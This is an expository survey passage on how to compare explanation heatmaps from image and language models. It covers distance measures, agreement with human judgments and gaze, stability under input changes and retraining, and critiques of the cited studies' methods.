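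For each photograph they made nine heatmaps, using class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and eight of its relatives. They ranked the nine by distance from the human map, once with each of 12 distance measures. A second group of 50 people then chose which of the nine heatmaps best explained the most important parts of the dog. Their votes gave a human ranking, and rank-biased overlap measured how closely each distance measure's ranking matched it.

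Bray-Curtis distance divides the L1 distance by the total heat in both maps. Canberra distance divides the absolute difference in each cell by that cell's total heat across both maps, then sums the results. Chebyshev distance is the largest absolute difference in any cell. Minkowski distance, as used here, is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute differences.

The table counts the photographs on which each distance came closest to the human ranking, including ties. The setting p controls how much weight the top of the ranking gets. At p = 0 only first place counts, at 0.5 first place has half the weight, and at 1 every depth counts equally.

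| Distance | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (1 − Pearson) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Manhattan (L1) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| EMD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Minkowski | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Bray-Curtis | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Euclidean (L2) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared Euclidean | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
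| Canberra | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Jensen-Shannon (square root) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chebyshev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Costa and colleagues consider p between 0.5 and 0.8 the most sensible range, and conclude that Manhattan and correlation distance best resemble human perception. Each came closest on six photographs, only one more than EMD. Cosine distance does best at p = 1. Even correlation distance missed people's favourite heatmap on at least nine of the 17 photographs, since choosing the favourite would have given it a perfect score on them at p = 0.

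The 12 distances also amount to only ten different tests, because two pairs always give the same ranking. Squaring the Euclidean distance doesn't change the ranking, and neither does replacing the Bray-Curtis distance b with weighted Jaccard, which equals 2b/(1 + b) and so always rises with b. It isn't clear whether the paper's EMD moves heat between positions, so its score is weak evidence of how the correct version would perform.

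The paper gives the full rankings for one photograph at p = 1. A score of 0 means perfect agreement with the human ranking, and a random ordering of the nine heatmaps would average about 0.56. Manhattan scored 0.33 and correlation 0.42. Eight of the 12 distances did worse than the random average: seven scored 0.60 and Canberra scored 0.68.

Another problem with the votes is that Grad-CAM and a variant called X-Grad-CAM had identical distances on every photograph. Costa and colleagues suspect a software bug, but there is a simpler explanation if both methods used the network's last feature maps. A ResNet50 averages each of those maps before its final linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map. Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradient therefore equals X-Grad-CAM's weighted average.

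People were therefore probably choosing between two copies of the same heatmap, which got 54 and 55 votes. The paper ranks Grad-CAM last of the nine methods, but the combined 109 votes would put it fourth, behind Score-CAM (174), SS-CAM (129) and IS-CAM (128) and ahead of LayerCAM (87). Splitting the votes also distorts the human rankings used to judge the distances.

A heatmap close to the human boxes isn't necessarily the one people should prefer. A box around a whole dog includes background in its corners, while a heatmap on the face alone may be a better answer to a question about the dog's most important parts. The study covers only one class and one model. It gives weak support for using Manhattan and correlation distance to compare a heatmap with human boxes, and it doesn't test them for comparing two heatmaps.

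### Predicting what people infer from a heatmap

Another way to test a similarity measure is to check whether it predicts what people conclude from a heatmap. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people expect a model to decide as they would, then compare its heatmap with the one they would have drawn. If the heatmap resembles what they would draw for "dog", they lean towards thinking the model answered "dog".

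The theory uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence. For a choice between "dog" and "cat", it becomes

odds of dog = prior odds × exp( λ (s_dog − s_cat) ),

where s_dog and s_cat are the heatmap's similarities to people's drawings for each label, and λ sets how strongly similarity affects belief. Suppose people start out 80% sure that the model said "cat", so the odds of "dog" are 0.25. If s_dog is 0.8, s_cat is 0.3 and λ is 4, the odds rise to 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, a probability of 65% for "dog".

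Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen without seeing a heatmap, and their answers supplied the prior. Another 46 guessed with a heatmap. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the regions they thought important for the correct label and for the alternative, and the researchers averaged their drawings.

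With cosine similarity, the theory's predictions for each photograph had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with people's success at guessing the network's answer. The researchers then changed one part of the theory at a time and measured the squared error on photographs left out of the fitting.

| Version | Extra squared error compared with cosine similarity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
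| L1 distance instead of cosine | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| Prior only, ignoring the heatmap | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Cosine, but with belief not rising steadily with similarity | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

L1 still achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement over the prior alone. Yang and colleagues attribute cosine's advantage to its psychological plausibility, but they also used min-max scaling on the maps for cosine and scaled them to sum to 1 for L1. Min-max scaling removes any uniform background from a heatmap, so it could account for some of the gap. A fair comparison would apply both measures to maps with the same scaling.

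The theory also predicts that people can reach the same conclusion from very different heatmaps. Suppose a heatmap has three cells, covering a dog's face, a dog's body and a cat, and people draw (1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "cat". The heatmaps (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the dog drawing and 0 to the cat drawing, so both should persuade people equally. Their similarity to each other is 0, so a large distance between two heatmaps doesn't necessarily mean that people will reach different conclusions about the model's answer.

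### Heatmaps and human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* used recorded gaze as its human reference and did not ask people to judge the maps. It compared a convolutional network (ResNet50), a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches, and Vision Mamba (ViM), which processes the patches as a sequence. It also included a second version of the transformer, ViT-F, which kept nearly all its weights frozen during training on the new task. The gaze came from 25 non-experts for photographs of birds, 20 viewers for faces, and one radiologist for chest X-rays.

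Jensen-Shannon similarity, chi-square similarity and Pearson correlation all rank the models in the same order on birds and faces (ResNet50, ViT, ViT-F, ViM), but not on the X-rays.

| Model and explanation method, chest X-rays | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square | Pearson | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM, MambaLRP | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 63.6% |
| ResNet50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 78.5% |
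| ViT-F, ViTLRP | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 | 73.8% |
| ResNet50, Ablation-CAM | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 78.5% |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 78.5% |
| ViT, ViTLRP | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 81.3% |

Jensen-Shannon and chi-square put the six rows in the same order, but Pearson's gives an almost unrelated order, with a rank correlation of −0.14. The agreement between the first two adds little evidence, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits always lies between about 0.36 and 0.5 times the chi-square sum. The paper reports a very strong rank correlation between all three scores and cites this as confirmation that its results are consistent, but this summary leaves out the reversal on X-rays.

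The ranking of models also depends on the explanation method, because each type of network was explained with a different one. Switching ResNet50 from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raises its Jensen-Shannon score on the X-rays by 0.19, which is more than the gap between ViM and ResNet50 with Score-CAM. These scores therefore can't show that one architecture relies more than another on the parts of an X-ray that a radiologist would use.

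The choice of measure matters just as much when the paper compares the models' heatmaps directly. On the X-rays, ResNet50's Grad-CAM heatmaps are closer to ViM's than to ViT's by Jensen-Shannon similarity (0.54 against 0.39), but closer to ViT's by Pearson correlation (0.22 against −0.01).

### Agreement with people and accuracy about the model

Costa and colleagues assume that the best explanation methods are those that most resemble human perception. But a heatmap is most useful when a model relies on something a person wouldn't. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, an accurate heatmap would highlight the watermark, far from any box that people drew around the horse, and people would probably vote for a different heatmap. Choosing explanation methods by such votes could favour those that hide the fault. Costa and colleagues also dropped the three misclassified photographs,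 where the model is more likely to have used evidence that people would find strange.

Yang and colleagues' results support this concern. Heatmaps raised the share of people who correctly guessed the network's answer from 33% to 47% when the network was wrong, but the share fell from 86% to about 83% when it was right. The heatmaps helped most when people's own expectations were poor predictors of the network's answer.

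In the gaze study, ViM had the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity to the radiologist's gaze and the lowest classification accuracy, while ViT had the lowest similarity and the highest accuracy. The paper warns against treating a model as better because it resembles human behaviour. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure a heatmap's faithfulness, since a heatmap can misrepresent a very accurate model.

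The same distinction applies to the distance between two heatmaps. A measure that perfectly matched human perception would give a small distance between guided backpropagation's heatmaps for a trained network and for a randomized network.

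## Experiments that change the input and keep the model

To see how changing the input affects the evidence a model uses, a researcher keeps the model f fixed, applies a change T to the input x, and measures the distance between the heatmaps h_f(x) and h_f(Tx). T can be a blur, a brighter exposure, a little random noise, a flip or a shift.

### Moving the second heatmap back

Blurring a picture leaves the dog where it was, so the two heatmaps already line up, but flipping the picture moves the dog. For example, if the dog is at the left end of a four-cell strip and the heatmap is (.7, .2, .1, 0), the dog is at the right end in the flipped picture.

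| Heatmap of the flipped picture | L1 distance as it stands | L1 distance after flipping it back |
|---|---|---|
| (0, .1, .2, .7): the heat follows the dog | 1.6 | 0 |
| (.7, .2, .1, 0): the heat stays on the left | 0 | 1.6 |

Without the flip back, the researcher would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. The right distance for any T that moves pixels is d(h_f(x), T⁻¹h_f(Tx)), where T⁻¹ undoes T. A crop has no full inverse, so the comparison must cover only the region that both images show. Rotating a heatmap by 45° and back blurs it slightly, and a researcher can measure this noise floor by rotating h_f(x) the same way and comparing the result with the original.

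A heatmap is invariant under T if h_f(Tx) = h_f(x), and equivariant if h_f(Tx) = T·h_f(x). If the model's output stays the same, one would expect invariance under a change of colour or contrast and equivariance under a flip or shift. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this into a score for a whole group G of changes, such as all shifts of an image:

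Equiv(x) = average over T in G of cos( h_f(Tx), T·h_f(x) ).

A group always includes the change that does nothing, which contributes a cosine of 1. For flips, this is one of only two cosines in the average, so the heatmap that stayed on the left scores 0.54 even though its cosine after realignment is only 0.07.

If rearranging an image's pixels never changes a model's output, the gradient heatmap is rearranged in the same way. To see this, let T be the rearrangement, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides gives Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x), and since Tᵀ is the inverse of T, ∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x). If doubling the brightness never changes the output, the same calculation gives ∇f(2x) = ½∇f(x). Halving the heatmap's values this way affects L2 distance but not cosine similarity.

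Crabbé and van der Schaar tested networks that are exactly invariant to shifts, using signals and images that wrap around at the edges. Some explanation methods still produced heatmaps that did not shift with the input. Gradient SHAP, for example, compares the input with a random baseline that does not generally shift with it. They recommend a baseline that shifts leave unchanged, such as a uniform image.

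Exact invariance is rare in practice, and gradients can lose their equivariance when the model is only approximately invariant. In networks trained on two sets of small photographs, the predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections throughout training, but the gradients did not stay equivariant. This can happen because a small change in the output can come with a large change in the gradient. For example, adding a ripple of 0.001·sin(1000·x₁) to an invariant model, where x₁ is the value of one pixel, never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it can change the gradient at that pixel by up to 1 in either direction.

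*DAVE* (2026) uses equivariance under small spatial changes as a criterion for heatmaps of vision transformers. Even a small shift changes what each of the network's patches contains. *HiLRP* (2026) shifted the input to Swin-T, a transformer that processes a picture in windows, by whole windows, and the output drifted by 0.07. The HiLRP heatmaps had a Spearman correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient heatmap, and the agreement fell as the drift grew. *HiLRP* concludes that its heatmaps track the model rather than the image. The 0.90 alone doesn't support that, because an edge detector's output also moves with the picture and would score close to 1 without using the model.

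It is also possible to build equivariance into a method. *Playing the Network Backward* computes heatmaps for several transformed copies, moves each one back and averages them. With a flip T, the average is

h̄(x) = ½[ h_f(x) + T⁻¹h_f(Tx) ].

Flipping a picture twice restores it, so h̄(Tx) = T·h̄(x) for any model. The flip distance between such heatmaps is therefore zero by construction and can't show whether f treats the two pictures differently.

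### Distance per unit of input change

A heavy blur will usually move a heatmap more than faint noise does. To compare their effects, researchers often divide the distance between the heatmaps by the size of the input change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the worst case near x:

L(x) = max ‖h_f(x) − h_f(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x′ within ε of x.

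This is a local Lipschitz estimate, after the mathematical term for a bound on how fast a function can change. For data such as records of yes-or-no answers, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the maximum over real examples within ε instead. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and define max-sensitivity:

SENS_max(x) = max ‖h_f(x′) − h_f(x)‖, over all x′ within r of x.

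With the same radius and norm, max-sensitivity is never more than r times the Lipschitz estimate.

Dividing by a small input change magnifies the noise floor. If two LIME runs on the same picture differ by 0.05, an input change of 0.01 gives a ratio of around 5 and a change of 0.001 gives around 50, even if neither change affects the model's output. This may be part of the reason Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME especially unstable on handwritten digits. However, they allowed only 40 evaluations when searching for LIME's worst case and 200 for most other methods, and a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum.

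The ratio is also a poor fit for flips and shifts. Moving a high-contrast picture by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, so ‖x − Tx‖ is large even though the content is the same. The ratio also depends on the pixel units. For heatmaps that sum to 1, storing pixels from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies it by 255. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal and use the estimates only to compare methods.

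Another option is to divide the heatmap distance by the change in the model's output. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, made heatmaps more stable relative to the input change but could make them less stable relative to the output change. For example, suppose that for the same input change, training cuts the heatmap distance from 0.4 to 0.2 and the output change from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio to the input change halves, but the ratio to the output change rises from 4 to 20.

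### Small changes that leave the prediction alone

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, studied 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly. They made heatmaps with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, and compared them by Spearman correlation and by the overlap of the 1,000 hottest pixels. As a baseline, they moved every pixel value randomly up or down by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. The predicted label stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed there. Changes designed to disturb the heatmap lowered both measures much further, again without changing the label or much affecting the model's confidence.

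Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 227 × 227 image would have about 2% of their pixels in common, so an overlap approaching 30% is far above chance. The measure also exaggerates the change a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the heatmaps, although small pockets of heat were sensitive. They also tracked how far each heatmap's centre of mass moved, which matched their own impression of the change better than Spearman correlation or top-1,000 overlap did.

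Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most disturb its gradient heatmap. The resulting heatmap looked very different, but a ResNet's probability for "bull mastiff" only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The search was too slow to run on more than a few photographs, so the result shows that such changes exist but not how common they are.

Coarser heatmaps can also change under slight noise. *CAMEO* (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 3,000 images of skin conditions and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after by SSIM. The mean SSIM was 0.758, and 24.8% of the images fell below 0.7, the paper's threshold for an unstable explanation. That percentage depends heavily on the threshold, since half the images scored below 0.766.

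### Visible distortions

*Explainers in the Wild* tested larger changes, including fog, blur, snow and JPEG compression at five strengths. It used a version of LIME to explain Inception-V3's predictions for 70 ImageNet photographs and their distorted copies. Standard LIME weights its partly greyed-out samples by how many patches they share with the original. The paper also tried weighting them by two measures of how similar pictures look to people, multi-scale SSIM and the normalised Laplacian pyramid distance (NLPD).

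| Weighting of the samples | Average squared L2 distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in common (cosine) | 1181 | 1012 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 739 | 745 |
| NLPD | 756 | 704 |

If the heatmaps had Inception-V3's usual 299 × 299 pixels, the totals of 1181 and 739 correspond to typical differences of about 0.11 and 0.09 per pixel.

The paper concludes that perceptual weighting makes explanations more robust. But squared distance also falls if every score shrinks, and shrinking all scores by 21% would be enough to reduce it from 1181 to 739. The weighting could cause this because LIME's linear model was a ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and does so more strongly when the samples have less weight. Cosine similarity or correlation would show whether the pattern of heat became more stable.

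The comparison included only pairs in which the model had the same top two classes for the original and distorted photographs. This ensures that both heatmaps explain the same classes, but it excludes most cases in which distortion disrupted the model's predictions. Of 6,650 possible pairs, 2,171 (about a third) qualified. For glass blur, 29 of the 70 photographs qualified at the lowest strength and three at the highest. An average over the qualifying pairs therefore describes distortions that the model largely withstood.

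### COSE

A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score doesn't change when the input does, so, as Yeh and colleagues point out, it has a max-sensitivity of zero. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, try to avoid rewarding it by also requiring heatmaps to change when the model's prediction changes. Their score has two parts:

- Consistency is the average SSIM between h_f(x) and h_f(Tx), over pairs with the same predicted class. Heatmaps of flipped, shifted or rotated pictures are moved back first.
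- Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over pairs with different predictions. These include pictures whose predicted class T changed, and pictures that the final model classifies differently from an earlier, partly trained version of itself.

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is low. A consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 give 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6. The uniform heatmap has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. Fresh random noise would also score close to 0, because its consistency would be low.

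Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM because its design draws on human perception, and they report similar results with Pearson correlation. They tested seven explanation methods on five image datasets and eight models (four network designs, each with two kinds of pre-training). The changes to the images included blur, contrast, brightness, colour, flips, shifts and rotations. They used the same changes during training so that the models would have seen such images before.

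| Explanation method | How it works | Average COSE |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weighted feature maps | 64.7% |
| BlurIG | Integrated gradients along a path of increasing blur | 63.2% |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path from a black image | 61.3% |
| LIME | Linear model on greyed-out copies | 60.1% |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies | 57.9% |
| Guided IG | Integrated gradients along an adaptive path | 54.7% |
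| Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM with second-order gradients | 54.6% |

Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 65% of the settings and the highest average consistency. It did worst on a dataset of 200 bird species, perhaps because its large hot areas miss the small details that separate similar birds. Empty areas shared by its heatmaps and the paper's SSIM constants (C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.03), which are much larger than usual, may both have raised its consistency.

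Daroya and colleagues also conclude that explanations are better for transformers than for convolutional networks. Transformers score higher in 34 of the 35 combinations of dataset and method when scores are averaged over the two designs of each type. But much of the gap comes from one convolutional network, ResNet50. With Grad-CAM++, the other convolutional network, ConvNeXt, scores higher than both transformers on all five datasets.

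Stronger changes to colour, contrast or sharpness affected both parts of the score, consistency and sensitivity, while stronger shifts and rotations made little difference. The direction of the colour, contrast and sharpness effects is unclear, because the paper's text says consistency falls and sensitivity rises, but a figure caption says roughly the opposite.

The sensitivity part assumes that the heatmap should change whenever the prediction does, which isn't always true. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which trains models to keep their heatmaps equivariant, describes a rotated milk can that an ordinary model misclassified as a cocktail shaker. The paper presents this as a case where the model's focus stayed the same and only the label changed. A heatmap that faithfully showed the unchanged focus would lose sensitivity points.

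### Unstable heatmaps and uncertain predictions

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) asked whether a model's uncertainty can predict which explanations will be unstable. They measured epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from having too little relevant training data. In a random forest, for instance, it is the variance of the trees' predictions.

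For tabular data, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their scores, which hides changes of sign, and compared the rankings before and after adding noise. They used Kendall correlation for single explanations, because it responds to local swaps in the order, and Spearman correlation for overall trends. For images they used SSIM, because pixel layout matters.

On three datasets, covering wine, dry beans and rice, explanations were much less stable for the examples with the most uncertain predictions. Dropping the more uncertain half of the examples raised the average Kendall correlation for a random forest from 0.740 to 0.777 on wine, from 0.821 to 0.937 on beans and from 0.879 to 0.965 on rice. But for LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, it lowered the average from 0.747 to 0.725.

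Across seven levels of noise on pictures of tomato leaves, average uncertainty and average SSIM had a Spearman correlation of −1.0. This result is weaker than it looks, because noise raised uncertainty and lowered SSIM at each step, which is enough to produce that correlation. It doesn't show that the more uncertain pictures at a given noise level have less stable heatmaps, though the paper shows a few leaves that fit this pattern.

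### When a heatmap ought to change

A large distance can come from an unstable explanation method or from a real change in what the model uses. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad heatmaps can change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of input change, where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the size of the noise added to copies of the input. This limit allows for both causes, because it is higher when the model is steeper or the researcher chooses a smaller σ.

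Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable a heatmap should be depends on its purpose. Suppose a classifier relies on the dog and on background specks that vary between pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the specks, even if they make the heatmap unstable, but someone who wants to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats may prefer a heatmap that shows only the stable evidence.

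A useful first step is to compare the model's outputs for the original and changed inputs. If the predicted class changed, or its score fell from 0.95 to 0.4, the model responded to the change in input, and a different heatmap is less surprising. An unchanged output is less informative, because the model may have produced it from different evidence.

A faithfulness check tests the heatmaps against the model's behaviour on each picture. Suppose blurring a picture moves the heat from a dog's face to the lawn. The researcher can cover the face and the lawn separately, in both the original and the blurred picture, and record how far the "dog" score falls each time.

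| Fall in the "dog" score | Face covered | Lawn covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Blurred copy, if the model changed its evidence | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Blurred copy, if the heatmap is wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Covering a region can mislead when the rest of the image contains enough evidence for the same prediction. If either the ears or the nose is enough to identify the dog, covering one of them barely lowers the score.

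Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring features with typical values. The output shifted more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, which they take as evidence that the explanations of confident predictions are more faithful. But confident predictions may shift more because their outputs start higher and can drop further. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the shift comes from replacing the highest-scoring ones in particular.

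Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure doesn't need a choice of regions. It draws random changes I to the input and compares the effect that the heatmap predicts with the real one:

INFD = average of ( I·h_f(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

For the model f(x) = 3x₁ with two pixels, the gradient heatmap is (3, 0). If the perturbation I lowers one pixel at a time by 1, the gradient heatmap has an infidelity of 0 and the uniform heatmap (1.5, 1.5) has an infidelity of 2.25. Both have a max-sensitivity of 0, so only infidelity separates them. But infidelity depends on the heatmap's scale. Doubling the gradient heatmap to (6, 0) raises its infidelity to 4.5, which is worse than the uniform heatmap's.

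*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested explanations of an AI-image detector on 184 images. Three gradient-based methods had max-sensitivities between 0.91 and 1.09, compared with 0 for constant heatmaps. Their infidelities were 3.31, 2.14 and 1.22, compared with about 1.1 to 1.2 for the constant heatmaps. The methods did no better than heatmaps that contain no information, but some of the gap could come from the scale of the methods' scores.

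Stability and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an explanation over slightly altered inputs lowers its sensitivity and, if done in moderation, often lowers its infidelity too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the real conflict is between describing the model at one exact input and describing it across nearby inputs. But more faithful heatmaps are not always more stable. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) compared eight ways of turning program files into pictures, and the type of picture with the most faithful heatmaps ranked seventh for stability under noise.

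## Experiments that change the model and keep the input

When two models process the same photograph, their heatmaps are already aligned, so any distance between them comes from the models or from randomness in the explanation method. Two models with the same architecture still differ slightly if they are trained with different seeds, the numbers that determine a training program's random choices. The distance between their heatmaps is the noise floor, and only a larger distance can support a claim that a new architecture or a compressed model uses different evidence.

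### Retraining with another seed

Watson and colleagues found in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that explanations can vary a lot with a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026). Watson's team also measured infidelity and sensitivity, to separate differences between models from faults in the explanations.

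The "Rashomon effect" means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. To find out which random choices matter most, Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 networks. Within a set, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training examples, only the dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a given tolerance of the best, with tolerances ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and measured what share of the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of features two heatmaps had in common. They compared two networks on an input only if both predicted the same class, so no distance came from explaining different classes.

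On tabular data, such as measurements of spoken letters, changing the starting weights generally gave less overlap than changing the order of examples or dropout. The gap was narrower on small pictures of clothing and everyday objects. The noise floor therefore depends on which random choices vary. If two networks share their starting weights, as in the paired runs of Tinauer and colleagues, a noise floor measured on networks with different starting weights may be too high for that comparison.

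Apicella and colleagues suggest that the gap is narrower on pictures partly because chance agreement is more likely there, since the top 10% of a small colour picture contains about 307 values and the top 10% of a data table only a few. That doesn't follow for the measure they used, because two random sets that each contain 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, whether there are 20 features or 3,000. Having more features only makes the overlap vary less around that average.

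Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured seed noise for networks that predict how authentic an AI-generated image looks to people. They froze the weights of six networks already trained on other images and trained a small network, called a head, to turn each one's features into a rating. They trained ten heads per architecture, with different random seeds and different training and validation images, and compared all 45 pairs of heatmaps for each test image.

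| Architecture | Grad-CAM, Pearson | IoU, top 5% | IoU, top 15% | IoU, top 25% | LIME, Pearson | LIME, IoU, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
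| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Chance IoU is about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.14 for the top 5%, 15% and 25% of pixels, so every value in the table is far above chance. The increase in chance IoU explains only part of the increase in the table's values from left to right. The networks' heatmaps also overlap more on the broad region that matters than on its hottest pixels.

Heatmaps could vary even when predictions were stable. Predictions from different DenseNet161 heads had an average correlation of 0.90, higher than the 0.84 for VGG16, but their heatmaps agreed much less. One possible reason is that the study computed DenseNet161's Grad-CAM from the last small layer of the network, which produces only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that the head receives. Heads may differ in how much they rely on those 48.

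The correlations of 0.99 probably understate the noise of full retraining. A Grad-CAM heatmap is a weighted sum of feature maps, and all ten heads use the same maps because the network is frozen. Suppose there are two feature maps, (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). A head that weights them 1 and 0.5 produces the heatmap (5.5, 2, 0), and a head that weights them 0.5 and 1 produces (5, 2.5, 0). These heatmaps have a correlation of 0.99 even though the weights are swapped. Retraining the whole network would change the feature maps too.

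### Changing the architecture

Re Depaolini and Hasson also compared heatmaps between architectures, after averaging the ten Grad-CAM heatmaps that each architecture produced for an image. The correlations were mostly low to moderate, much lower than those between seeds, and varied widely from image to image. LIME heatmaps also agreed weakly across architectures.

The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, because the study used Pearson correlation between single heatmaps within an architecture and Spearman correlation between averages across architectures. Still, averaging removes noise, so it should favour agreement across architectures. If single heatmaps from different seeds have a correlation of r, and the noise in each is independent, then two averages of m heatmaps have an expected correlation of

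R = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r).

For the average of ten heatmaps, R is 0.97 for DenseNet161 and 0.98 for EfficientNetB3. Even if the two architectures used the same evidence, noise would limit the correlation between their averages to √(0.97 × 0.98), or about 0.975. Noise from retraining the heads therefore explains almost none of the disagreement.

Architecture doesn't necessarily explain the rest. Each frozen network came from a single earlier training run, and Barlow Twins learned from images without labels while the others used labels. Two copies of ResNet152 trained separately from scratch might also produce different heatmaps. The distance between two such copies, each with its own head, would provide the noise floor that is missing here.

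The study's other explanation method, multiscale pixel masking, covers square patches around each pixel and records how far the predicted rating falls. Its heatmaps were nearly uncorrelated across architectures, except those of VGG16 and VGG19, which had a correlation of 0.35. The method is so slow that the researchers used only one head per architecture and did not compare seeds. The near-zero correlations could arise because the architectures rely on different evidence or because the heatmaps are noisy.

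The VGG networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps differed most from the others, and there is independent evidence that these networks used different information. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by detecting quality. With the part that quality explains removed, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks. However, VGG's last convolutional layer has a finer grid than ResNet's (14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7 for an image of this size), which could by itself lower the correlation between their heatmaps.

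### Chance agreement and repeated runs

A similarity of 0.45 between two models' heatmaps is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated heatmaps are and how similar two runs of one model are. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues measured both for language models in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one segment of the text at a time, and recorded how much the log-odds of "true" against "false" changed. The list of changes is the text equivalent of a heatmap. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared Pearson correlation (r²) between the two lists over all the segments. The median r² across the 55 pairs was 0.451.

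To estimate how much agreement would occur by chance, they shuffled one model's values among segments and recalculated r². The result depended on which segments they allowed to exchange values.

| Segments that traded places had in common | Median r², all segments | Median r², passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Their role and position in the text | 0.000 | 0.000 |
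| Also the correct answer | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| Also the answer each model gave | 0.175 | 0.017 |
| No shuffling | 0.451 | 0.404 |

The 0.175 comes from the question. Deleting the question moves any model away from its answer, so two models that gave the same answers agree to some extent regardless of the question's content. Passage sentences have no such shared pattern, so 0.404 is the cleaner measure of whether two models use the same content.

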